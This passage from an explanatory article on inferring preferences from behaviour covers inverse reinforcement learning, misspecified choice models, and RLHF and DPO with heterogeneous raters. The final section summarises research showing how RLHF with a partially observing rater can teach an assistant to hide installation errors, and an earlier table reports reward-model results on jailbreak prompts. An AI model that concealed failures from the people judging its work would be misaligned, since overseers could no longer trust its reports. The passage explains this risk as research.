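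Even with a known reward, the inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. If Nadal planned the whole game when serving to Federer, his choices would imply beliefs under which he wins 64 per cent of his service games. If he planned only to win the current point, the implied figure would be 81 per cent. He actually won 79 per cent. A model in which the server plans one point at a time fitted best in four of the ten pairings, one in which he considers only the current serve in three, and one in which he plans the whole game in one. In the other two, a model that didn't require optimal choices fitted best.

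The server's choices alone also can't determine his beliefs. In any given situation, the frequencies of the three directions give only two independent numbers, while his beliefs consist of six probabilities. The rest of the information comes from the results of the serves and the formula for the probabilities. The estimated beliefs are therefore a compromise between fitting his choices and fitting the results, and they may be more accurate than his real beliefs.

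Another objection is that servers may know things that the data leave out. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that servers may have lasting private information, such as knowledge of a player's health. They reply that a strategy based only on public information would still win more games on average than the players' actual strategies. But this is true only if the win rates in the records would stay the same when a server changed strategy.

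For example, the records don't include where the receiver stands. Suppose a serve to the left always wins 65 per cent of points. A serve to the right wins 80 per cent if the receiver is out of position, which happens half the time, and 50 per cent otherwise. A server who notices where the receiver stands will serve right only when the receiver is out of position, and he will win 72.5 per cent of points. The records would show that serves to the right win 80 per cent and serves to the left 65, so always serving right would look better, but it would win only 65 per cent.

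Nobody has shown that this explains the results in tennis. Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that the outcome probabilities changed between years or during matches. This counts against some kinds of private information, but not against the possibility that servers watch the receiver. They suggest field experiments as the real test, and expect receivers to adapt to a new strategy, which would reduce the gains.

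### Filling gaps in the record

Even when the record has gaps, the agent may have known the state. The observer has to consider what could have happened in the missing steps and how likely each possibility is under the reward being tested.

In the miniature garage, suppose the manager keeps a low-mileage engine in the first year, the second year's records are missing, and the bus has a low-mileage engine at the start of the third. He normally replaces 5 per cent of low-mileage engines and 50 per cent of high-mileage ones. There are three possible histories:

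| Mileage in the second year | Decision in the second year | Probability, including low mileage in the third |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.534 |
| Low | Replace | 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.038 |
| High | Replace | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 |

The sum, 0.697, is the probability of what the observer saw. The observer calculates this sum for each trial reward and chooses the reward that makes the visible parts of all the records most likely. The table also gives a 23 per cent chance that the manager replaced the engine in the missing year. If the observer filled every such gap with the most likely history, they would never count a replacement there, and would overestimate the cost of replacement.

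The observer can sum over the possibilities as above if pages go missing at random. But if a page is missing because the bus was in the workshop, its absence is evidence of a replacement, and the observer has to include that in the calculation.

Robots that learn by watching often miss part of the record because walls and other objects block their view. Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi studied a robot that had to get past two patrolling robots undetected. It could see only part of their route, so it had to infer what they were trying to do and predict where they would go while out of sight. Since the view is blocked only in certain places, losing sight of a robot narrows down where it is, and the time it takes to reappear is evidence about what it did there.

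Bogert, Doshi and colleagues later used the EM algorithm with the missing steps, rather than hidden types, as the unobserved variable. In 2022, Prasanth Suresh and Doshi summed over the missing steps directly and also allowed for errors in the robot's observations. Their method did better than the earlier technique on a toy problem and on a robot arm that learned to sort onions by watching a person.

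Summing adds no information about places the observer never sees. If the patrolling robots always take five steps behind a wall, the observer can't tell which of two five-step paths they prefer, unless the paths have features that also appear where the observer can see.

### Copying an expert who sees more

Even an observer who only wants to imitate the expert may face these problems. Copying what the expert does in each recorded situation can fail when the expert acts on something the observer can't see.

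Suppose a driver brakes whenever the car in front shows its brake lights, which happens 20 per cent of the time. The imitator learns from overhead footage in which the lights aren't visible. If nothing else in the footage predicts them, the imitator can only learn to brake at random 20 per cent of the time. It would match the driver's braking frequency but still do the wrong thing 32 per cent of the time, however much footage it had.

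A hidden variable doesn't stop an imitator from matching the expert's outcomes if it affects only the expert's choice, or if the recorded variables account for any connection it creates between the choice and the outcome. Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim turned this into a test in 2020. The observer draws a diagram of all the variables, including the hidden ones, with an arrow from each variable to those it affects, and then removes the arrows that leave the expert's action. If some set of variables that the imitator can see blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome, the imitator can get the same distribution of outcomes as the expert by copying how often the expert takes each action given those variables.

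Using every available variable can make imitation worse. Suppose a van driver goes north when his delivery list has a northern address, which is half the time. The northern road is icy half the time, independently of the list, and he has an accident whenever he drives on it in icy conditions. A lamp in the depot is on if the delivery is to the north or the road is icy. The driver ignores the lamp and has an accident on 25 per cent of trips.

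Now suppose that the imitator sees the lamp but not the list or the ice, and that only accidents matter. When the lamp is on, the driver goes north two-thirds of the time, so the imitator does the same, but the road is also icy two-thirds of the time. The imitator has an accident on 4/9 of the trips with the lamp on, or a third of all trips. If it ignored the lamp and went north half the time, it would have accidents on a quarter of trips, like the driver. The imitator does worse when it follows the lamp because the lamp links its choice to the ice, which had no connection to the driver's choice.

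The test depends on the diagram, and the observer may not be able to tell from the records alone whether an arrow is missing. It also checks only whether the imitator can match the expert's results, not whether the observer can find the expert's reward.

In 2023, Kangrui Ruan, Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to IRL. They gave conditions under which an imitator can do as well as the expert despite hidden influences, even if the two have different information and different actions available. If the imitator also knows the form of the reward, it may do better than the expert. In the van example, an imitator that knew only accidents mattered would never go north.

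## Do the assumptions hold for real human preferences?

Helping a person, or judging whether a policy is good for them, requires knowing their reward, while imitating them does not. Every estimator of the reward so far relies on assumptions about how people's preferences lead to their actions. The usual assumptions are that people know the true probabilities of what will happen, plan optimally, respond to choice shocks of a known form, and have a fixed reward. The observer must also know the reward of an anchor action, or the formula for the whole reward.

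### Testing the assumptions

The tennis servers, who presumably want to win, seem to have mistaken beliefs about their own serves. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2025 laboratory study by Mu and colleagues, who traced people's poor choices to beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule. Methods that never model the transitions, such as GLADIUS, have the same problem, because they use what the records show happened next as a stand-in for what the person expected.

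Rawat and Rust cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself and beats every human player, as evidence that people don't plan perfectly. This is weak evidence about a decision like Zurcher's, which is far simpler than chess and which he made every month for years. But Rawat and Rust also note that few researchers have studied how to infer rewards from people who settle for a good enough option.

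Econometricians chose the Gumbel distribution for convenience, not from measurements of the choice shocks. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites a study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard choice models. So the models are not exactly right, though the differences may be harmless. A more serious worry is that people repeat the same mistakes, which don't average out as the records get longer.

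The assumption of a stable reward also looks doubtful. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The order of the questions in a survey can also change how people assess their own values. An observer could fit the choices better by adding the digits to the state, but the digits' influence on those choices is hardly a preference.

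We can't use choice data to test the anchor assumption, which is that some action has a known reward in every state. For broad questions about what somebody wants from life, it is hard to think of such an action. Doing nothing, for example, is worth more to a tired person than to a bored one.

### Mistaking circumstances for preferences

Steinhardt and Evans examine what happens when an observer gets these things wrong. They were responding to proposals, notably by Stuart Russell, that AI systems could learn human values through IRL.

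An observer can misread someone's preferences by being wrong about what that person could do or knew. If the observer wrongly thinks an action was available, they may conclude that the person was keen to avoid it. Someone who walks to a café without knowing it is closed may appear to like walking, and someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it. An observer working from video must also decide what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it isn't clear that the blow reveals anything about his values.

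People also make errors in how they weigh the future. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last one. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting brings a small penalty and no benefit. But suppose Alice gives everything after today half its proper weight. The work has a value of −1 to her, and the finished task has a value of 3. Working today is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to her, while working tomorrow seems to be worth 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1, so she puts it off. She makes the same calculation every day until the ninth. She then works because the alternative is to get nothing.

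Steinhardt and Evans simulated two observers of such a person. One assumed that Alice plans optimally apart from random noise, and after six days it was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished the task on the ninth day, this observer attributed all her behavior to noise and ended up knowing little more than at the start. The other observer allowed that she might give too much weight to the present, and it never became confident that she didn't care about the task.

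Long-term plans are hard to detect in short records of behaviour. Companies often have brief records of many people instead of long records of a few. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to election polls that question different voters each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 per cent, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her and 4 per cent away. Long records can also be incomplete. A website may record that a student read course notes every evening but not that she passed the exam and got an internship, so she may appear to read the notes for pleasure.

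Even with complete records, a model with the wrong reward can predict behaviour better than one with the right reward. Suppose somebody spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks, and does one with probability 0.99 each day, has a log likelihood of −5.60 over the 100 days. A model that includes the goal, but is imprecise about daily behaviour and gives each day's action a probability of 0.94, has a log likelihood of −6.19. An observer who chose the model with the better fit would infer the wrong reward, and would expect the person to continue the boring task even if somebody offered a short cut.

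Steinhardt and Evans use an example from language modelling to argue that the right model may not end up predicting best, even though it can also predict details such as which boring tasks the person picks. Linguists describe sentences as trees, but models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models with trees built in.

### What hidden types repair and what they disguise

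Including hidden types in the model helps when people's preferences differ and the data follow each person for long enough. It can also make a mistaken belief look like a preference.

Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. Suppose that half the patients wrongly think it works and take it 80 per cent of the time, while the other half, who are otherwise alike, know it doesn't and take it 20 per cent of the time. With long enough records, the EM algorithm would find both groups and both percentages. But an observer who assumes that every patient's beliefs are correct would conclude that the first group likes the drug 2.77 units more than the second. If a campaign then convinced everyone that the drug is useless, the observer would still expect patients to take half of all doses, when they would actually take 20 per cent.

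The observer could similarly explain Alice's behaviour using a hidden state, such as a dislike of work that disappears on the ninth day. The observer might then expect her to miss a deadline on the third day, when in fact she would do the work that day.

In both cases the hidden variable improves the fit, which makes the observer less likely to notice the error. Adding a hidden variable corrects the model only if the observer lets the types differ in the right respect. Steinhardt and Evans's second observer in effect did this by treating Alice's way of discounting as the hidden variable. In the drug example, the types would need to differ in their beliefs, and the observer would need evidence about those beliefs, such as what each patient had read.

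### Why behaviour can't reveal irrationality by itself

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer cannot learn from the data how rational a person is without further assumptions, such as which biases to allow for. They split any explanation of behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, the procedure the person uses to get from the reward to a choice. The planner contains all of the person's biases.

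They assume the observer has the best possible data, a list of what the person would do in every situation. The table applies their argument to a bus manager and gives five explanations, all of which imply the same decisions.

| What the manager wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Low costs | Plans fairly well, with some biases |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine, whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment | Takes the best action for now and ignores the future |
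| To avoid doing exactly what he does | Takes the worst action for now |
| High costs | Plans as in the first row, but to get as little as possible of what he wants |

When the observer could assume that the manager chose optimally, watching him on different bus routes was enough to tell most rewards apart. Watching him on different routes doesn't help here, because each explanation already accounts for what he would do on every route.

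We can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any such program has to contain enough information to produce the manager's behaviour, and a few more lines turn it into the second, third or fourth explanation, so these are all close to the shortest possible. The fifth, whose reward is the opposite of the first's, needs only two more minus signs.

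Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation in the first row is longer than the three in the middle, because it has to include the size of every bias in every situation, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects the price of chocolate than of wine. This is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple rule for it. The argument about opposites doesn't rely on this conjecture, but it does depend on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. They also show that taking the program's running time into account as well wouldn't solve the problem.

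Rust assumed one planner rather than searching over all possible planners, so none of this shows that his estimates are wrong. The proof shows that no amount of data could replace that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as a mistake. They point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions.

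### Ways to supply what behaviour leaves out

One reply is to list the likely biases and estimate them along with the reward. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short planning horizons and for excessive weight on the present. The approach can correct for a listed bias, but psychologists have documented hundreds, and one left off the list will still distort the reward estimate.

Another option is to learn the planner from tasks where the observer already knows the reward, as with the tennis servers. This deals with the absurd explanations in the table, at least for those tasks, because the observer can reject the idea that a player who wins most of his matches is trying to lose and failing. But the observer then has to assume that the player plans in the same way elsewhere, and someone who misjudges his serves may still make very good decisions about his savings. Armstrong and Mindermann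 describe *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* as a promising first try at learning a planner. It starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases.

Evidence about the agent's internal reasoning could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her call is the same either way, but a record of her reasoning would show whether she was studying her cards or her opponent, and whether she called because she expected to win. To get such a record from a human brain, an observer would first have to work out what each signal represents.

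An observer that asks people what they want still has to assume that their answers are honest and well informed. It also has to choose between the different answers people give when the order of the questions changes.

### How wrong can the choice model be?

All of these replies leave the observer with a choice model that is at best roughly right. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that IRL may be a workable way to learn human preferences if the error in the inferred reward is proportional to the error in the choice model, and that researchers should probably give up on IRL if it is not.

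A wrong choice model is harmless if the person acts just as the model would predict for a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when the difference between them comes from shaping, from multiplying by a positive number, or from moving reward between possible next states without changing the average.

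For example, suppose a woman's choices are twice as noisy as the observer assumes. She behaves like someone with the assumed noise and half the reward, so the observer infers every reward at half its true size but still ranks all policies correctly. If she is noisier only when tired, the inferred rewards are not all off by the same factor, and the observer may wrongly conclude that she cares less about outcomes when tired.

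To measure errors that do matter, the observer needs a sensible distance between rewards. Simple subtraction is a poor measure because doubling a reward changes its values but no preferences, while a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, first remove the effects of shaping and of moving reward between next states, then scale both rewards to the same length. The resulting distance is 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for exact opposites. A choice model counts as robust to a given error if every reward that fits the data is within a chosen distance of the true one. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the choice model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

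The miniature garage shows how this can happen. The manager's discount factor is 0.9, but suppose the observer thinks it is 0.8. If the observer knows that replacement costs the same at either mileage and that low-mileage engines cost nothing to run, the error is small. The observer infers a running cost of 1.56 for a high-mileage engine instead of 1.39.

Without that knowledge, the observer can add any shaping term that leaves behaviour unchanged at a discount factor of 0.8, even though the same term changes behaviour at 0.9. At 0.9, one such term is equivalent to a yearly bonus of 10 units for keeping a high-mileage engine and 2.5 for keeping a low-mileage one. An agent that pursued the resulting reward at 0.9 would almost never replace a high-mileage engine, while the real manager replaces half of them. The error grows without limit as the shaping term grows.

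A wrong discount factor causes the most error when the observer can also choose among rewards. Skalse and Abate's definition allows the observer to rule out some rewards in advance. In the garage example, the error was small when the observer did this and unlimited otherwise. An earlier analysis by Hong and colleagues assumed that a single reward fits best, which Skalse and Abate consider untrue of most real data. Econometricians make this assumption hold by adding an anchor or a formula.

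A slight change in behaviour can also have a large effect on the estimates when an action is rare. Suppose the manager would deliberately replace only one brand-new engine in 100,000, but workshop mistakes raise the rate to one in 1,000. The rates differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but Hotz and Miller's formula uses the logarithm of the rate, so the estimated advantage of keeping an older engine is too low by 0.9 × log 100, or 4.1 units.

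### Predictions that came true

Models that make all these assumptions have nevertheless predicted how people would behave in new conditions. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) studied a programme in Mexico that paid families to send their children to school. They estimated a model from families that didn't receive the subsidy and used it to predict the subsidy's effect. According to Rawat and Rust, the model accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed in a field experiment.

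None of the families in the estimation had been offered the subsidy, so its effect had to be predicted from something that varied among them, such as the wage a child gives up by going to school. The prediction would have failed if families had responded to the subsidy quite differently from an equal change in wages.

But the test can't show that the inferred reward is correct, because rewards that differ only by shaping all predict the same response to a subsidy. Their predictions would differ for a reform that made pupils less likely to fail a year.

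Rawat and Rust mention another kind of success, in which rewards inferred by Zhuang and colleagues (2024) guided self-driving vehicles well in situations absent from the training data. The Google Maps model also predicts well. These successes don't contradict Skalse and Abate, who prove what can go wrong but not how often it does. They allow that a choice model might be free of error in a narrow domain, and driving and choosing a route are narrow domains in which people have a lot of practice.

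### From prediction to welfare

Economists also use these models to say who would be better off. In the Danish study of car taxes, they concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens. Supporting such a conclusion takes more than a correct prediction of what people would buy.

Suppose parents send their children to school half the time. They value the future benefit of a year at school and the child's lost wages at 2 units each. A subsidy of 1 unit raises attendance to 73 per cent and costs the state an average of 0.73 units per family. If the parents are right about the benefit, the subsidy is worth 0.62 units to them, which is less than it costs. Now suppose the true benefit is 4 units and the parents underestimate it. Attendance still rises to 73 per cent, but the average family gains 1.08 units, because more children get an education that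 is worth more than their parents think. The field experiment would give the same result in both cases, even though the subsidy is worth its cost only in the second.

A different experiment could separate these two cases by convincing the parents of the true benefit. If the benefit was 4 units and they had underestimated it, attendance without a subsidy would rise to 88 per cent. If they had been right all along, attendance would stay at 50 per cent.

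There may be no such experiment for Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks or is sure he would relapse. A reward that includes a love of smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of conditions. Most of us would still hesitate to say that he values smoking, or to build an assistant that offers him cigarettes. We judge this from our experience of addiction, which isn't in the record of his choices.

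Some authors suggest relying on the choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. This assumes only that careful choices reveal what a person values, not that all choices do. Steinhardt and Evans think turning the idea into a practical and safe algorithm remains a challenge.

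## Do the methods carry over to training language models on human feedback?

Chatbot developers already infer people's preferences from their choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. The developer fits a reward function to many of these comparisons, then trains the model to write answers that score highly.

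Most of the terms from earlier sections have a counterpart here. The prompt and the text written so far are the state. Each *token*, a word or piece of a word, is an action by the model. The rater's unrecorded circumstances, such as her income or how she read the instructions, are the hidden type. Comparison frequencies play the part of choice probabilities, and developers usually assume that

chance of preferring y to y′ = exp r(x,y) / [ exp r(x,y) + exp r(x,y′) ],

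where x is the prompt. This is the softmax rule with two options, known in this field as the Bradley–Terry model.

### A choice without a future

A rater who has picked an answer moves on to an unrelated prompt, so she has no later consequences to consider, like a bus manager with a discount factor of zero. Her log odds of preferring one answer equal the difference in reward between the two. There is therefore no Bellman equation to solve, and Hotz and Miller's method would save no computation. The developer runs an ordinary logit regression, usually with a neural network because hardly any pair of answers comes up twice.

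The reward also becomes easier to identify. If all raters share one reward, unlimited comparisons determine it up to a constant for each prompt. That constant doesn't affect training, since the model never chooses between prompts. It matters only if the developer wants to know whether the best answer to a hard question is any good. Finding that out would take something like an anchor action.

The problems caused by hidden types remain, and with only one comparison from each rater, they are as serious as they were with one year of records from each bus.

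This comparison with a manager who ignores the future fails if the rater thinks about the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user can choose a rough draft, worth 1 unit to her now and another 2 after a follow-up question, or a finished answer worth 2.5 with no follow-up. She picks the draft because it is worth 3 in total. A developer who ignores the follow-up infers that the draft is the better answer, although by itself it is worth 1.5 units less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that preferences in interactive systems apply to whole exchanges instead of isolated responses.

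### Reading a reward from the model's probabilities

In the usual training method, the model gets the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is a weight λ times the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], where π₀ is the starting model. This works like the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy IRL, except that it pulls the policy towards π₀ instead of towards equal probabilities. By the same calculation as before, the best policy makes π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) exp[r(x,y)/λ], so

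r(x,y) = λ log[ π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ] + C(x),

where C depends only on the prompt. When the developer compares two answers to the same prompt, C cancels. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π until the recorded comparisons are as likely as possible. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

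Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 10 per cent and answer B 20 per cent, and training raises A to 30 per cent and leaves B unchanged. With λ = 1, the implied reward of A exceeds that of B by log 3, or 1.10 units, which corresponds to 75 per cent of raters preferring A. With λ = 0.1, the difference would be only 0.11 units. Training would then have to multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to match the same 75 per cent preference.

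DPO's formula closely resembles Hotz and Miller's, which also turns log-probabilities into values, up to an unknown function of the state. But Hotz and Miller use the probabilities of the agent whose values they want to know. DPO uses those of the model being trained, even though the raters made all the choices.

In DPO, the log-probability of a whole answer gives its reward, but the log-probability of a single token also includes the value of what may follow. Suppose the starting model opens with "Yes" or "No" equally often and always continues each in the same way. Raters don't care about the first word, but they value the explanation after "Yes" 1.10 units more than the one after "No". With λ = 1, the trained model opens with "Yes" 75 per cent of the time. Training changes only the first word's probability, so reading rewards token by token would wrongly assign the explanation's reward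 to "Yes". When the log-probabilities are summed over the whole answer, the future values cancel, as in reward shaping.

DPO also relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that choice shocks follow a particular distribution. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) drops that assumption and treats the distribution as completely unknown. It still assumes that all raters share an average reward and that their shocks don't depend on the prompt or the answers, which hidden types would violate.

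### What pooled comparisons add up to

Developers usually combine comparisons from many raters without recording who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted reward ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer is preferred to another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often.

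One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. To see how the count works, suppose there are three answers and raters always pick the one they like better.

| Answer | High-income raters (60%) | Low-income raters (40%) | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
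| Essay advice only | 1st | 3rd | 0.60 |
| Essay advice and grants | 2nd | 1st | 0.70 |
| Grants only | 3rd | 2nd | 0.20 |

Sixty per cent of raters prefer essay advice to the mixed answer, and 60 per cent prefer it to the grants-only answer. All of them prefer the mixed answer to the grants-only answer, so the mixed answer has the highest average win rate. The fitted reward therefore predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer the mixed answer to essay advice, when only 40 per cent do.

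The result here is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the grants-only answer, which nobody ranks first. If the developer had left that answer out, essay advice would have come top. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by lying. If the high-income raters claimed to prefer the grants-only answer to the mixed one, the mixed answer's count would fall to 0.40 and essay advice would win.

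Pooled comparisons can't give us each answer's average value to people, even if that is the reward we want. Suppose high-income raters value essay advice at 10, the mixed answer at 1 and grants only at 0, while low-income raters value them at 0, 2 and 1. Essay advice then has a higher average than the mixed answer, 6.0 against 1.4. If the values are instead 2, 1 and 0 for high-income raters and 0, 10 and 1 for low-income raters, the mixed answer has the higher average, 4.6 against 1.2. Every comparison comes out the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such data.

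The fitted reward does rank answers by average value, under mild conditions, if the hidden context acts like a choice shock. This means it adds independent noise with the same distribution to the value of each answer. Income doesn't work that way, because it raises the value of some answers and lowers that of others.

Later work reaches similar conclusions about strength of preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that methods which minimise an average loss over anonymous comparisons can't in general estimate how much the strength of preference varies between raters, even with unlimited data. *The Sign Estimator* finds that the standard method gives too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones, and proposes another way to combine preferences.

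### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the network outputs a mean and a variance, and in another, it outputs the probability of each of several fixed scores. When an answer's range is wide, raters seem to judge it by different standards.

They tested this on a public data set in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which criterion each rater had used. In the mean-and-variance version, the text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness ratings alone, 77 per cent on the harmlessness ratings alone and 53 per cent on both together. The lower figure for the combined ratings showed that the reward model lacked information that affected the raters' choices.

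They then compared pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one, and how often it agreed with raters on which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. The cautious versions score each answer near the bottom of its estimated range.

| Reward model | Ratings used | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
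|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the caution, since without it both new models did worse than the standard one. Caution is sensible when raters disagree about harm, but in the college example it could count against information that a minority badly needs.

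The method also doesn't find groups of raters. It treats the scores of the two answers in a comparison as independent, although the same person judges both. It can therefore show that raters disagree about an answer, but not which opinions the same raters tend to hold.

When raters split evenly between two answers, each half may strongly prefer a different answer, or all of them may be indifferent and pick at random because the form doesn't allow a tie. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how far comparison data can separate lasting differences between raters from ties hidden by a forced choice.

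### Training a model for each type of rater

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025, first posted in 2024), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis use the EM algorithm to look for the groups directly. Their method resembles Arcidiacono and Miller's without the future values. It starts with one copy of a language model for each type of rater. When training each copy, it weights each rater's comparisons by the probability that she belongs to that copy's type.

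Each round is therefore a weighted version of ordinary DPO, but it trains several language models instead of one. As is usual with EM, training may also miss the best solution. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), which uses a related algorithm, proves only that training settles at a point where small changes no longer help.

Chidambaram and colleagues also ask whether the types can be identified from the data at all. Suppose half of the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. The two groups cancel out, so in every comparison each answer wins half the time, just as it would if nobody cared about length. With one comparison from each rater, no number of raters is enough to distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one.

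Chidambaram and colleagues' remedy is to ask each rater to choose among three answers. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, and each step in length is worth 2 units to half the raters and −2 to the others. The short and long answers then win 44 per cent of the time each, and the medium one 12 per cent. If nobody cared about length, each would win a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that such choices determine the whole distribution of preferences if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the features vary enough, and raters see answers chosen independently of their preferences.

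The same three percentages would also appear if everyone disliked medium-length answers. Assuming that the reward changes steadily with length rules this out. The developer could also check by asking some raters to compare only two answers. Medium-length answers would usually lose these comparisons if everyone disliked them, but would win half of them if the raters formed the two opposed groups.

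Another solution is to collect several comparisons from each rater. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that no fixed number of two-way comparisons per person is enough, but their proof covers only the case of one comparison each. If each rater in the divided population compares a long answer with a medium one twice, on different prompts, the probability that a randomly chosen rater picks the long answer both times is 0.39, compared with 0.25 if nobody cared about length. Many developers could get this information by recording which comparisons came from the same rater.

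To test the three-way choice, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made a single choice between short phrases describing a person. For each personality, the table shows how often the best of the trained models agreed with that personality's preferences.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
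| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Adding a third option improves results for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but slightly worsens them for the third personality. Part of the gain may come from the extra information in a choice among three options rather than two. All the methods still perform far worse than the models trained with known types, though those models also had more data. These results suggest that one choice per rater is a slow way to find the types, even when the data make it possible to identify them.

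In the other test, simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 questions from opinion polls, so repeated choices could reveal the types. Averaged over the four countries, EM's models matched their choices 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.0 per cent for a single model and 74.0 per cent for separate models for known countries. Knowing the country improved the match by only one percentage point, so the test is weak evidence of how well EM finds types. EM's models did, however, separate preferred from rejected answers by a wider margin.

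A developer who has found the types still has to decide what to do with a new user whose type is unknown. Chidambaram and colleagues combine the models for each type into a single model that minimizes the largest loss of any group. In the polling test, this reduced the largest loss from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73. But they calculate each group's loss from the reward implied by its trained model, so a mistake about the types would also affect the measured losses.

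The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists two papers from 2026 that use another kind of feedback, the time people take to respond. A quick answer may be a sign of a strong preference, so response times could supply some of the information about preference strength that pooled comparisons lack.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Sometimes the rater cannot observe the hidden variable. A language model that searches the web or runs commands on a computer may have access to far more information than the person who judges the result. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what RLHF rewards in this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened and compares the expected value of the outcomes under that belief, with the usual choice shocks. The developer treats the rater's choices as if she had seen everything.

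In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using invented figures, that a successful installation is worth 5, leaving the system alone is worth 0, and a failed installation is worth −5 whether or not the error is visible. When the rater sees neither an error nor a success message, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant left the system alone and a 20 per cent chance that it hid a failure, so she values what she sees at −1. She therefore prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 98 per cent of the time, though they are equally bad.

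Now suppose an installation has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. Attempting it has a true expected value of −2, so the assistant should leave the system alone. But under the learned reward, attempting the installation and hiding any failure is worth 0.8, while leaving the system alone is worth −1. Training would therefore teach the assistant to attempt the installation and hide any failure.

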